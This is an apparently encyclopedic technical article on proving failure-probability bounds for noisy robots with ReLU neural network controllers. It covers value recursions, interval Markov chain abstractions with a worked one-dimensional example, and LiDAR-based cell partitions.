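# Formal safety verification of noisy systems with neural network controllers

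## What is certified: noise, a neural controller and a bound on failure

In formal safety verification of noisy systems with neural network controllers, a branch of control theory and computer science, researchers try to prove mathematically that a machine controlled by a neural network will avoid dangerous states for a stated time with at least a stated probability. The machine may be a robot in a room full of obstacles, a car in a corridor or an aircraft near another aircraft, and random disturbances such as wind or wheel slip affect its motion. A typical result is that, from any starting point in a given region, the probability of a collision within the next six steps is at most 2 per cent.

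Formal verification differs from testing. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an attempt to prove that an existing program satisfies a precise specification. Falsification, the search for a run that breaks the specification, is easier and needs fewer assumptions, but a search that finds no failure does not rule out failures in untried runs.

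### The closed loop

The proof concerns the machine and its controller together, because each control input depends on the current state and each new state depends on that input. The pair is the closed-loop system, and one step of it has the form

x′ = f(x, u(x), w)

Here x is the current state (for example, a robot's position and speed), u(x) is the control input the network computes, w is a random disturbance and x′ is the state one step later. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) treats the values of w at different steps as independent draws from a single distribution.

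Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Verification of Stochastic Systems with ReLU Neural Network Controllers*, study the special case x′ = Ax + Bu + w, with fixed matrices A and B and Gaussian noise w. Their robot carries a LiDAR scanner, which measures distances with laser beams. The scanner turns the state x into a list of measurements y = d(x), and a network with three hidden layers turns y into the control input:

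h₁ = max(0, W₁y + b₁), h₂ = max(0, W₂h₁ + b₂), h₃ = max(0, W₃h₂ + b₃), u = W₄h₃ + b₄

Training fixes the matrices W and the vectors b. The function max(0, z), applied to each entry separately, is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Each neuron is therefore either off and outputs zero, or on and outputs its input unchanged. A list of which neurons are on is called an activation pattern. For all inputs with the same activation pattern, the whole network is a single affine function (a matrix times the input, plus a constant), as *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) sets out. For example, the two-neuron controller u = −max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1) has three straight pieces: its output is 0 for negative x, −x for x between 0 and 1, and −1 for x above 1.

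Two neurons allow four patterns, but only three occur here because the second neuron cannot be on while the first is off. In general, n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ patterns, so even the robot's controller, with only 32 neurons, allows up to 2³², or 4,294,967,296. Real networks tend to have far fewer. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) bounds the average count in freshly initialised networks by roughly the number of neurons raised to the power of the input dimension, which is about a thousand for 32 neurons and two inputs. A proof about one particular trained network cannot rely on that figure, because it is an average over random networks and a LiDAR controller has many more than two inputs.

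ReLU networks dominate this literature because they are made of simple linear pieces. Manganaris and colleagues note that many verification tools handle only shallow or moderately deep networks of this kind, while robot builders increasingly use transformers and diffusion models.

### The failure probability and its exact recursion

Some states are unsafe, such as those in which the robot overlaps an obstacle. The failure probability is the probability that the system, from a given starting state, enters an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. Laurenti and Lahijanian use the complement, the probability of staying safe at every step up to the horizon. Sun and colleagues use a slightly different quantity, the probability Pₖ(x) that the robot is in an unsafe state at step k, regardless of what happened before. They call this the "safety probability", although a higher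 value means the robot is more likely to be in an unsafe state.

The probability of being in an unsafe region at a given time can be much lower than the probability of having entered it by then. Suppose a robot beside a forbidden strip drifts into it with probability 0.1 at each step and, once inside, drifts out with probability 0.5. After two steps, the probability of being in the strip is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14, while the probability of having entered it at some point is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The difference of 0.05 is the probability that the robot enters at the first step and leaves at the second.

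The difference disappears if every unsafe state is made absorbing, so that a system that enters one never leaves. No run can then fail and recover, so the probability of being in an unsafe state at step 2 is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, the same as the probability of failure within two steps. The change is harmless for collisions, since what happens after a crash doesn't affect whether one occurred.

With that convention the failure probability obeys an exact recursion. Write Vₖ(x) for the probability of failure within k steps from state x. With no steps left, V₀(x) is 1 if x is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. For each further step,

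Vₖ₊₁(x) = 1 if x is unsafe

Vₖ₊₁(x) = E[Vₖ(f(x, u(x), w))] if x is safe

where E is the average over the noise w. In words: the value is 1 on unsafe states, and elsewhere it is the expected value one step later. For the robot beside the strip, V₁ = 0.1 and V₂ = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, as before. Laurenti and Lahijanian prove that the recursion, which they count backwards from the horizon, gives the exact probability for any fixed controller whose input depends only on the current state and the time. *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming* (2022) credits a 2008 work by Abate and colleagues with the version in which the best control input is still to be found. *Dynamic Bayesian Networks as Formal Abstractions of Structured Stochastic Processes* (2015) gives the mirror image, with value 1 on the safe states at the horizon.

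The recursion is hard to run on a real system because the state space is continuous and every point needs a value, whereas the safe region in the strip example was a single state. The difficulty appears even in the simple system x′ = x + w, where w is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 and the safe region is the interval from −1 to 1. One step is easy to compute. From x = 0.9 the noise must exceed one standard deviation for the state to leave the region, so V₁(0.9) is about 0.16. Two steps require integrating V₁, itself a Gaussian integral, against another Gaussian over the safe interval, and the result has no elementary formula. Each further step adds another layer of integration. A neural controller makes the integration harder because the average next state follows a different affine formula in each activation region, so the integrand changes form at every boundary between regions.

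An upper bound is much easier to get, because averaging preserves order. If a simpler function U is at least Vₖ at every state, then the average of U one step later is at least the average of Vₖ, which is Vₖ₊₁. One can therefore start from any function at least as large as V₀, average one step ahead, round the result up to a simple function, and repeat until the horizon. The result is never below the true failure probability. If the simple functions are constant on each of finitely many regions, or cells, the calculation runs on a finite graph, such as an interval Markov chain, in which each transition probability is known only to lie between two limits.

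### Sound and tight bounds

A bound on the failure probability is sound if it is never below the true value, given the model, and tight if it is close to the true value. The number 1 is a sound bound for every system, so the difficulty is finding a sound bound that is also reasonably tight.

Laurenti and Lahijanian give an example with the noisy interval above, a start anywhere between −0.25 and 0.25, and a horizon of ten steps. One certificate proves a failure probability of at most 0.1725, and a cruder certificate of the same type proves only that it is at most 1. Both bounds are sound, but the true probability is lower. For a symmetric walk like this one, the chance of having crossed a level by step ten is at most twice the chance of being beyond it at step ten, which puts the failure probability below 0.02. A high bound from a sound method therefore does not show that a system is dangerous.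 Here the better certificate overstates the risk by a factor of at least eight, and an engineer who needs a guarantee of 5 per cent would have to reject a system that meets it.

Whether a proof needs an upper or a lower bound depends on the property being verified, and a bound in the wrong direction does not certify it. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) points out that guaranteeing safety requires an upper bound on the value function of the safety recursion, whereas guaranteeing that the system reaches a goal while staying safe requires a lower bound on a similar-looking value function.

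Floating-point arithmetic can also make verification unsound. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish proofs about a network's full-precision output from proofs about the output that the deployed machine computes in floating point. They built networks that detect the order and precision of the floating-point operations and change their behaviour accordingly, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. A proof about the formula for u therefore does not automatically hold for the values of u that the deployed hardware computes. The networks were adversarial by design, so the result does not show that ordinary controllers fail in this way.

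### Reachable sets under Gaussian noise

Much of the work on neural controllers does not use probability. In *Closing the Loop*, a 2026 work on verifying neural feedback systems, the model contains a set of admissible perturbations, and the question is whether any trajectory can enter an unsafe state. Reachability analysis answers such questions by computing a set that contains every state the system could reach and checking whether that set includes any unsafe state. For bounded disturbances this is a strong guarantee, since it holds even if an adversary picks the disturbance.

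Gaussian noise is unbounded, so in the robot model x′ = Ax + Bu + w, the robot can reach any region of the space in a single step with nonzero, though possibly very small, probability, provided the noise acts in every direction. *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Control Systems* (Jafarpour, Liu and Chen, 2024) gives the continuous-time version: for pure Brownian motion, the classical reachable set is the entire state space at any time after zero. Asking only whether the system can reach an unsafe state therefore doesn't distinguish good controllers from bad ones.

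One way to handle unbounded noise is to cut it off at some large value and analyse what remains, but the proof must then account for the probability of the part cut off. Jafarpour and colleagues instead look for a set that contains the state at a given time with probability at least 1 − δ. They compute the reachable set of the system without noise and widen it by a margin that covers the random deviation. Their margin grows in proportion to √log(1/δ), where earlier techniques gave √(1/δ). Reducing the risk from 1 per cent to one in a million therefore widens the margin by a factor of about 1.7, compared with 100 under the older scaling. *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube* (2025) shrinks the safe set by the margin instead, then uses any deterministic method to check that the noiseless system stays inside the smaller set up to the final time. Yes-or-no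 reachability methods are thus still useful under noise, although the resulting safety guarantee is probabilistic.

Unbounded noise is also why the guarantees cover only a finite horizon. Under such noise, the state eventually leaves any bounded safe set with probability 1, as *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) notes, so a guarantee of permanent safety would be false. A failure bound means very little without its horizon, because the bound grows with the number of steps. If the chance of leaving the safe set is at most 0.001 at each step, the failure probability is at most about 10 per cent over 100 steps and 63 per cent over 1,000.

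### Two meanings of "confidence"

Sun and colleagues look for starting states from which the robot avoids collision "with a predetermined confidence", by which they mean a threshold on the failure probability. They call a state x (p, k)-safe if Pₖ(x) is at most p. In statistics, "confidence" instead means the probability that a guarantee computed from random data is correct. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) uses two separate numbers for methods that verify by sampling. ε bounds the rate of safety violations, and β bounds the chance that an unrepresentative sample has made that bound wrong.

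In the claim "at most 1 per cent failures, with 99.9 per cent confidence", the 1 per cent limits how often the system fails, and the 99.9 per cent is the probability that randomly collected data will give a valid limit. If the engineers happened to collect unrepresentative data, the true failure rate could be much higher than 1 per cent. A bound proved from a known noise distribution doesn't depend on a sample, so it needs no confidence level. Sun and colleagues call such bounds "correct by design" and those from sampling methods "probably correct".

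*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) surveys the assumptions behind guarantees for machines that combine software with physical parts. It finds that readers often cannot tell whether a published bound limits the probability of a collision or rules out collisions under a fixed disturbance.

### What every proof assumes

*Alignment Monitoring* (2025) observes that formal verification traditionally assumes the model faithfully represents the real system. For a noisy system with a neural controller, this assumption has several parts, each of which can fail independently.

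Sun and colleagues test their method on a point robot with no momentum, whose next position is its current position plus the control input plus noise. The recursion requires the distribution of the noise, w, and assumes that its draws are independent from step to step. A gust of wind that lasts for ten steps violates independence even if its strength at each step follows the assumed distribution. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) makes the broader point that probabilistic guarantees rest on assumed distributions that may not hold in practice, and that the methods cope badly when the distribution shifts.

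The sensor model is the assumption whose failure is best documented by experiment. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) verified neural controllers for a small racing car that steers by LiDAR. Their yes-or-no analysis showed that, from any start in a 20 cm range, the car would drive for seven seconds without coming within 0.3 m of a wall. The model assumed that each laser ray returns the distance to the nearest wall, but some surfaces in the real corridor were reflective, and a reflected ray gives the same reading as open space. Ivanov and colleagues then drove the car ten times per controller, first with most of the reflective surfaces covered and then with them exposed. Two of the verified controllers each finished nine of ten runs safely with the surfaces covered. With them exposed, one finished no runs safely and the other finished two.

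The proofs may still have been useful. With the reflective surfaces exposed, five other verified controllers each completed nine of ten runs. The two that crashed in eight and ten of their ten runs had been harder to verify, since the tool succeeded only after it had split the starting range into finer slices. Ivanov and colleagues read this as a possible sign of sensitivity to small changes in input. But the theorem did not cover missing rays, and it held for both groups of controllers.

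The last assumption concerns how time is modelled. A model that advances in steps counts a failure only if the system is in an unsafe state at the end of a step. The racing car had a top speed of about 2.4 m/s and was sampled ten times per second, so it could travel about 24 cm between samples. If it hit a corner but was clear of it at the samples before and after, a check at the sampling instants alone would miss the collision. Ivanov and colleagues avoided this by modelling the car's motion in continuous time. *Collision Probabilities for Continuous-Time Systems Without Sampling* (Frey, Steiner and How, 2020) describes this "corner-cutting" and also a problem with very short steps. A common shortcut adds up the probabilities of being in collision at each step, which counts the same crash many times when the steps are very short. In the strip example, the sum is already 0.1 + 0.14 = 0.24,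 while the true probability is 0.19.

The recursion with absorbing states does not double-count, so it can safely use shorter steps. But covering the same stretch of real time then takes more steps, so any bound that rounds up at every step will accumulate more slack.

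## A one-dimensional system, bounded by hand with an interval Markov chain

When the state is a single number, a table of Gaussian probabilities is enough to carry out the rounding-up scheme on paper. Take a system that moves along a line, with a two-neuron network that pushes it back towards zero:

x′ = x + u(x) + w, with u(x) = −0.5 max(0, x) + 0.5 max(0, −x)

The noise w is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and the safe set is the interval from −2 to 2. Whichever neuron is on, the network outputs −x/2, so it acts as a linear controller and the closed loop is x′ = x/2 + w. This system is simple enough that numerical integration gives the true failure probability, so we can see how far above it each bound lies and why.

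We divide the safe set into three cells, L = [−2, −1), M = [−1, 1] and R = (1, 2]. A fourth, absorbing node, "outside", represents every state below −2 or above 2.

### Bounds on a single step

From state x, the next state is Gaussian around the mean m = x/2. The probability that it lands between a and b is

Φ((b − m)/0.5) − Φ((a − m)/0.5)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. As x runs over M, the mean m runs from −0.5 to 0.5. The transition bounds out of M are the smallest and largest values of this formula over that range.

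The probability of staying in M is highest, Φ(2) − Φ(−2) = 0.9545, when the mean is in the middle of the cell, and lowest, Φ(1) − Φ(−3) = 0.8400, when the mean is at either end of its range. The probability of moving from M to R rises with m, from 0.00135 at x = −1 to 0.1573 at x = 1. From R, the mean lies between 0.5 and 1, and the same formula gives the other columns below, with L as the mirror image of R.

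| Next node | From M, lower | From M, upper | From R, lower | From R, upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.8400 | 0.9545 | 0.5000 | 0.8400 |
| R | 0.00135 | 0.1573 | 0.1573 | 0.4772 |
| L | 0.00135 | 0.1573 | 0.00003 | 0.00135 |
| outside | 0.00006 | 0.00135 | 0.00135 | 0.0228 |

These figures are rounded in the usual way. A verifier would round lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so that rounding could not make the result unsound.

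The four nodes and their intervals form an interval Markov chain. A feasible distribution is any set of transition probabilities that lie within the intervals and add up to one. Every state in a cell produces a feasible distribution, but some feasible distributions don't come from any state.

The bottom row comes directly from the probability of leaving the interval from −2 to 2. Inferring it from the other rows would give a much looser upper bound, because the lower bounds for M, L and R add up to only about 0.843. From those alone, the probability of leaving could be as high as 0.157, more than a hundred times the direct upper bound of 0.00135.

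Ignoring how the network's output depends on x similarly weakens the bound. In the example, x and u(x) partly cancel, so their sum stays between −0.5 and 0.5 on M. If an analyst bounds them separately, with x between −1 and 1 and u(x) between −0.5 and 0.5, the sum can only be shown to lie between −1.5 and 1.5. The one-step failure bound for M then rises from 0.00135 to 0.159.

Methods for larger networks therefore track how the output depends on the input. In *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2022) enclose the network on each cell between two linear functions of the state. The two functions bound a region that contains every possible next-state mean, and they search that region for the smallest and largest transition probabilities. Their networks describe the system's entire one-step motion and have up to five hidden layers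 of hundreds of neurons each. As in the example, a single absorbing node covers everything outside the safe set.

### Three bounds for two steps

The failure bounds for one step are the upper limits in the bottom row, which are 0.00135 from M and 0.02275 from L or R. These are exact for the worst states in each cell, the ones furthest from zero.

For two steps from a state in M, the recursion averages the one-step risk over the places where the system might land. Write p(M), p(L), p(R) and p(out) for the probabilities of landing in each node. The failure probability is then at most

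p(out) × 1 + (p(L) + p(R)) × 0.02275 + p(M) × 0.00135

It remains to decide which probabilities to put in. The laziest choice is to use every upper bound at once:

0.00135 + 0.3146 × 0.02275 + 0.9545 × 0.00135 = 0.0098

This is sound because no term can be larger than the value used for it. But the four upper bounds add up to 1.27, so the sum includes 27 per cent more than the total probability of 1.

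Worst-case allocation removes the surplus. It hands out probability to the most dangerous node first, up to that node's upper bound, then to the next most dangerous, and stops when the total is one. The outside node gets 0.00135, L and R get 0.1573 each, and only 0.6840 remains for M:

0.00135 + 0.3146 × 0.02275 + 0.6840 × 0.00135 = 0.0094

The improvement is small because all the surplus was sitting on M, the safest node.

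A much larger gain comes from the lower bounds. Every state in M sends at least 0.8400 of its probability back to M, so the allocation must set that amount aside before it fills the dangerous nodes. After the outside node has taken its 0.00135, only 0.1587 is left for L and R together:

0.00135 + 0.1587 × 0.02275 + 0.8400 × 0.00135 = 0.0061

The true failure probability for the worst state in M, which is x = 1 or x = −1, is about 0.0022.

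Summing the upper bounds ignores the fact that probabilities add up to one, which loosens the bound by 0.0004. Using upper bounds alone also ignores the fact that no state can be close to both ends of M. From x = 1, the system moves to R with probability 0.1573 and to L with probability 0.00135, and from x = −1 these probabilities are swapped. Yet the allocation that gives 0.0094 assigns 0.1573 to each. In this example, the lower bound on M happens to exclude that combination, and the remaining allocation is exactly the distribution from x = 1.

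The last gap, from 0.0061 down to 0.0022, therefore comes from giving every state in a cell the risk of the worst one, not from the intervals. When the system moves from x = 1 into R, it usually lands near the inner edge, where the one-step risk is low. The average risk over the states where it lands is about 0.0037, but the calculation uses 0.02275 for all of them.

### Why worst-case allocation is sound

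An upper bound on the failure probability stays sound if no step underestimates that probability, so the proof only has to show that worst-case allocation never does. Suppose each node c has a number Uₖ(c) that is at least Vₖ(x), the true k-step failure probability, for every state x in c.

Now take any state x in a safe cell, and let pⱼ(x) be the probability that its next state lands in node j. Averaging one step ahead gives

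Vₖ₊₁(x) ≤ Σⱼ pⱼ(x) Uₖ(j)

The true probabilities pⱼ(x) lie within the transition bounds and add up to one, so they form a feasible distribution. The right-hand side is therefore at most the maximum of the same sum over all feasible distributions.

We still have to show that worst-case allocation finds that largest value. Any other feasible distribution gives some node less than its upper bound while a less dangerous node gets more than its lower bound, if we treat nodes with equal risk as interchangeable. Moving probability from the less dangerous node to the more dangerous one keeps the distribution feasible and raises the sum. Repeating this until no such move exists gives the worst-case allocation, so its value is a valid Uₖ₊₁ for the cell.

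The argument does not depend on which state produces the worst distribution, or on whether any state does. Laurenti and Lahijanian present the same step as a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum under linear constraints. Because of its special structure, sorting the nodes by risk and filling them in order solves it without a general-purpose solver.

Repeating the calculation extends the bound to longer horizons, and small differences between the rules grow. For ten steps from M, worst-case allocation with both kinds of bound gives 0.055. Summing the upper bounds gives 0.28, because some of the surplus probability compounds at each step. The true value is below 0.007, because the chances of being outside at each step sum to 0.0067, and that sum double-counts as in the strip example. Even the best of the three rules is therefore too high by a factor of at least eight after ten steps,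 compared with less than three after two.

### Smaller cells

The last gap comes from treating all states in a cell alike, so we can reduce it by making the cells smaller. If we split L at −1.5 and R at 1.5, most of the probability that reaches the right-hand side from x = 1 lands in the cell between 1 and 1.5, whose one-step bound is only 0.0062. The two-step bound from M then falls from 0.0061 to 0.0042. With eight equal cells of width 0.5, the bound for the same starting states falls to 0.0033.

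The split also brings back an earlier loss. With five cells, the worst-case allocation puts probability 0.0214 into the cell next to −2 and another 0.0214 into the cell next to 2, which no single state can do. If the calculation considered only distributions that some real state produces, the bound would be 0.0038 instead of 0.0042.

*Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) gives a two-dimensional example of the same defect. Its interval model allows a distribution that gives two cells zero probability, although the real system lands in one of them with probability at least one fifth. Gracia and Lahijanian exclude such distributions by adding bounds on the total probability of groups of cells. Merging, which the LiDAR robot's verification uses, also bounds distant cells jointly. If the transition probability is a product with one factor per coordinate, further constraints can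 be added, and these matter most for systems with many state variables.

Laurenti and Lahijanian show how much a finer partition tightens the bound, using the noisy interval from before, again over ten steps. With cells of width 0.1, the interval chain bounds the failure probability at about 0.25, which is worse than the 0.1725 from the better of the two certificates described earlier. With five times as many cells, each of width 0.02, the bound falls to 0.025, well below the certificate's. The true failure probability is 0.0116.

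Laurenti and Lahijanian also prove that the interval bound converges to the true probability as the cells of a uniform grid shrink, provided the safe set is a bounded box and the transition probabilities change smoothly enough with the state. Their proof requires the cell width to shrink in proportion to the permitted error divided by the horizon. With n state variables, halving the width multiplies the number of cells by 2ⁿ, so a partition that is easy to handle in one dimension soon becomes too large to compute with as n grows. They describe the convergence rate in their proof as conservative and, as a more practical check, recommend running the recursion a second time with the smallest allocation in place of the largest. The second run gives a lower bound on the failure probability, and the difference between the two bounds limits the error for each cell.

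### From bounded parameters to continuous systems

Interval models came from research on planning under uncertainty, not from control. In *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, Givan, Leach and Dean (1997) introduced a family of Markov decision processes (MDPs) that share the same states and actions but whose transition probabilities and rewards may vary within given limits. One use they proposed was aggregation, in which a single state stands for many underlying states with different transition probabilities. A cell in a partition is an aggregate of this kind, containing infinitely many states.

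The journal version, *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* (2000), places these models within a larger class with imprecise parameters and identifies them as a special case that can be solved efficiently. The sorting trick makes this possible. The true ranking of the states by risk is unknown in advance, so the algorithm ranks them by its current estimates, computes the extreme allocation for that ranking, updates the estimates and ranks again. *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes* (2013), the online edition of a 1997 paper by the same three researchers, proves that this procedure converges to valid lower and upper values. The procedure remains standard. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) still makes the worst-case choice separately at each state and action, once for the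 lower values and once for the upper ones.

*Formal Verification and Synthesis for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Lahijanian, Andersson and Belta, 2015) turned the idea into a complete method for continuous states. It covers systems of the form x′ = Fₐ(x, w), where the label a selects one of finitely many modes of motion. The state stays in a polytope (a region with flat sides), and the noise w comes from a known distribution. The abstraction is an interval Markov chain if there is one mode, and a bounded-parameter MDP, now more often called an interval MDP, if there are several. In the MDP, the controller picks the mode and an imagined adversary picks a feasible distribution.

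An interval chain can be read in two ways. It can represent a single ordinary Markov chain whose fixed but unknown probabilities lie within the intervals, or it can let the adversary pick a new distribution each time the system visits a node. Lahijanian and colleagues explicitly adopt the second reading. A partition needs it because a run can return to the same region at a point with different transition probabilities. In the one-dimensional example, a run can pass through M at x = 0.9 and return two steps later at x = −0.3.

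Lahijanian and colleagues write specifications in probabilistic computation tree logic, a formal language that can express more than avoiding unsafe states, such as "with probability at least 0.95, the system reaches a goal without first visiting a bad state". For each cell, the algorithm computes lower and upper bounds on the probability of satisfying the statement and compares them with the threshold. It then classifies the cell's states as definitely satisfying the specification, definitely violating it, or possibly satisfying it. The last group includes cells where some states satisfy the specification and others violate it, and cells whose bounds are too loose to tell.

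Refinement deals with this undecided group. The algorithm picks the undecided cell with the widest gap between its two probabilities. Among the cells the system could reach from there within the horizon, it splits the one with the widest transition interval. Where possible, it cuts along the dynamics, which works only with bounded noise. If part of a cell moves into a particular neighbour for every possible noise value, that part becomes its own cell, and its transition interval to that neighbour shrinks to exactly one.

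Lahijanian and colleagues also prove a bound on how quickly the uncertainty grows. If ε is the width of the widest transition interval and N is the largest number of successors of any node, the gap after k steps is at most ε(N + N² + … + Nᵏ). This bound is too loose to be much use beyond a single step. In the one-dimensional example, ε is 0.34 and N is 4, so the bound after two steps is 6.8, while the actual gap is at most 0.034. Lahijanian and colleagues acknowledge that the bound grows exponentially and, for longer horizons, recompute the probabilities after each split instead of using it.

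Their verification experiment used a linear system with two state variables on a square four units wide, initially divided into 16 cells. The goal was to bring the gap for every undecided cell below 0.05. For a one-step question about hitting an obstacle, this took 88 refinements, 310 cells and 4.8 hours. Finding the states that reach a destination with probability at least 0.9 while avoiding obstacles took 371 refinements, 1,163 cells and 51.4 hours. When the task was to choose the best of three modes, the model grew to 4,489 cells. Abstraction then took 114.8 hours and refinement 252.6 hours, but computing the strategy took only 2.2 hours.

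Lahijanian and colleagues attribute most of the verification time to the numerical integration needed to obtain the bounds; propagating them through the finite graph took little computation. They searched for the smallest and largest transition probabilities by evaluating a grid of points 0.01 apart within each cell. The true extremes may lie between those points, so the intervals could be slightly too narrow, and the soundness theorem covers the experiment only up to that numerical error. A strict proof would need either a formula for the extremes, as in the one-dimensional example, or intervals widened to account for the grid spacing.

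### Grids with a separate error bound

An older approach uses one representative point in each cell, so it doesn't need to search for extremes. It computes ordinary transition probabilities from that point, solves the resulting Markov chain as if it were the real system, and adds an error term large enough to cover all the other points. Laurenti and Lahijanian trace this line of work to Abate, Katoen, Lygeros and Prandini (2010), among others. *Formal Abstractions for Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Systems* (Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani, 2014) developed it further using grids with adaptive cell sizes.

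The error term is easy to derive for the one-dimensional system. Suppose two states in the same cell are a distance r apart. Their next-state distributions are the same Gaussian curve with the centre shifted by r/2. For any function with values between 0 and 1, such a shift changes the average by at most the peak height of the curve times the shift, which is 0.798 × r/2, or about 0.4r. Replacing a state by its representative therefore costs at most 0.4r in each step, and these costs add up over the horizon H:

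error ≤ 0.4 × r × H

where r is now the largest distance from any state to its representative. The constant 0.4 is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the transition probabilities change as the state moves. It depends on the noise, since a narrower Gaussian has a higher peak, and on the controller, since a network whose output changes steeply shifts the curve further.

With the three original cells and their midpoints as representatives, the ordinary chain gives a two-step failure probability of 0.0004 from M. The true value at x = 1 is more than five times higher, so this figure alone is not an upper bound. The distance r is 1 in cell M, which makes the error term 0.8 and the certified bound about 0.8. The interval chain gives a bound of 0.0061 with the same cells. Reducing the error term to 0.001 would take about 1,600 equal cells, while the interval chain came within 0.0011 of the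 true value with eight cells.

The difference arises because the error term uses the steepest possible change in probability for every cell and treats that change as though it always moved probability from perfectly safe states to certain failure. In the interval chain, moving probability from M to R increases the risk only in proportion to the difference between their risks, about 0.02. Lahijanian and colleagues make the same criticism of the earlier methods, whose conservative error bounds generally led to more cells than the accuracy required. Adaptive grids help by using small cells only where the probabilities change quickly.

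*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes the two approaches as accounting for the same error in different places. The older approach tightens the specification. To certify a failure probability of at most 1 per cent with an error of 0.2 per cent, the finite chain must have a failure probability of at most 0.8 per cent. The newer approach includes the error in the model as intervals.

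Representative points still take less computation, because they require no optimisation over each cell, and some software offers both options. *StocHy* (2019), a tool for verifying stochastic systems, builds ordinary Markov chains for systems with additive noise and interval MDPs for systems with finitely many actions. Intervals are more accurate in the published comparisons. *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021), a survey, reports that the abstraction of Lahijanian and colleagues has a smaller one-step error than an ordinary chain. *Efficiency through Uncertainty* (Cauchi, Laurenti and colleagues, 2019) computes the intervals for linear systems by convex optimisation instead of point-by-point evaluation. It reports errors orders of magnitude smaller than those of existing abstraction methods, and verifies models with more than ten continuous variables.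 Those results depend on linear dynamics, for which the next-state means of a cell with flat sides again form a region with flat sides. A neural controller generally bends that region wherever a neuron switches on or off.

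## A LiDAR-guided robot: bounding the chance of moving between cells

The LiDAR robot of Sun and colleagues has a controller that bends regions in this way, with the further complication that the network's input is a list of distances to walls instead of the robot's position. The robot moves in a flat workspace with polygonal obstacles. From state x, its next state is Gaussian around the mean

m(x) = Ax + Bu(x)

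*Safe Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a talk on the same method, lists natural disturbances and modelling errors as sources of the noise w. Modelling errors fit the assumptions badly, because the proof requires the noise to be drawn independently at each step, and a mistake in A or B tends to push the robot the same way every time.

The abstraction is a graph with one node per cell. The edge from cell Sᵢ to cell Sⱼ has a number P̂(i, j) that is at least the probability of moving into Sⱼ in one step from any state in Sᵢ. Sun and colleagues call this an upper bound probabilistic transition graph. It is an interval Markov chain with every lower bound set to zero, so it lacks the lower bounds that tightened the one-dimensional example most.

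Finding P̂(i, j) requires maximising a Gaussian probability over all positions in the start cell. The position affects that probability only through a laser scanner and a neural network. The method makes each part of this maximisation problem linear.

### Cells in which the laser readings are linear

Sun and colleagues take their partition from *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, in which a different team, Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018), verified a similar robot without noise. The scanner sends out N beams in fixed, evenly spaced directions. Each beam measures the distance r to the nearest obstacle or wall, and the network receives the vector from the robot to the point the beam hits.

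Suppose a beam with unit direction e hits a wall on the line a·z = b. The distance is then

r = (b − a·x) / (a·e)

and the network receives r times e. Since a, b and e are constants, the reading is an affine function of the position x. Take a vertical wall at x₁ = 10 and a beam that points up and to the right at 45 degrees. From position (6, 3), the beam hits the wall at (10, 7) and the reading is (4, 4). One step to the left, the reading is (5, 5).

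The formula fails when the beam moves off the end of the wall. If the wall stops at height 8, the beam from a robot at (4, 3) passes over the end and hits something else, because it is at height 9 when it reaches the wall's line. The reading jumps when the robot crosses the line that runs backwards from the wall's corner along the beam direction, here x₂ = x₁ − 2.

Sun, Khedr and Shoukry therefore draw a segment backwards from every corner along every beam direction until it meets an obstacle. These segments and the edges of the obstacles cut the workspace into cells. Within a cell, each beam always hits the same wall, so a single affine formula gives the entire laser reading. They divide any other components of the state, such as speed, into small equal intervals.

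The scanner must keep a fixed heading, as on a quadrotor that holds its yaw angle constant. If the scanner turned with the robot, e would depend on the state and the readings would no longer be affine.

The number of cells depends on the map and the sensor. For a workspace with 12 corners, the partition has 137 cells with 8 lasers, 23,347 with 120 and 142,487 with 298. The largest partition took 87 seconds to compute. Sun, Khedr and Shoukry describe the growth as exponential in the number of lasers and corners, but their counts rise roughly with the square of the number of lasers. The growth cannot be faster than quadratic, because M segments in a plane create at most about M² regions.

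The cells are therefore as small as the laser readings require, regardless of the noise. A large open area that no segment crosses remains one cell, even if the risk varies greatly within it. Sun and colleagues later refine the partition by splitting such cells.

### From a target cell to an augmented set

A convex cell is the set of points that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, one for each face:

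aₗ·x ≤ bₗ

The robot lands in the cell only if its next position x′ satisfies the inequality aₗ·x′ ≤ bₗ for every face l of the cell. Satisfying all of these inequalities can't be more likely than satisfying any one of them, so the probability of landing in the cell is at most the smallest of the face probabilities P(aₗ·x′ ≤ bₗ).

Each face probability is easy to calculate. The quantity aₗ·x′ is a one-dimensional Gaussian variable with mean aₗ·m and some standard deviation sₗ. If the noise is equally strong in every direction and aₗ has length one, sₗ is the standard deviation of the noise. The probability of satisfying the inequality is therefore

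Φ((bₗ − aₗ·m) / sₗ)

This is at least q exactly when

aₗ·m ≤ bₗ − sₗ Φ⁻¹(q)

where Φ⁻¹(q) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability q. The result is the original inequality with a different constant on the right. Each face of the cell has moved parallel to itself, and the condition now applies to the mean m instead of the random position x′.

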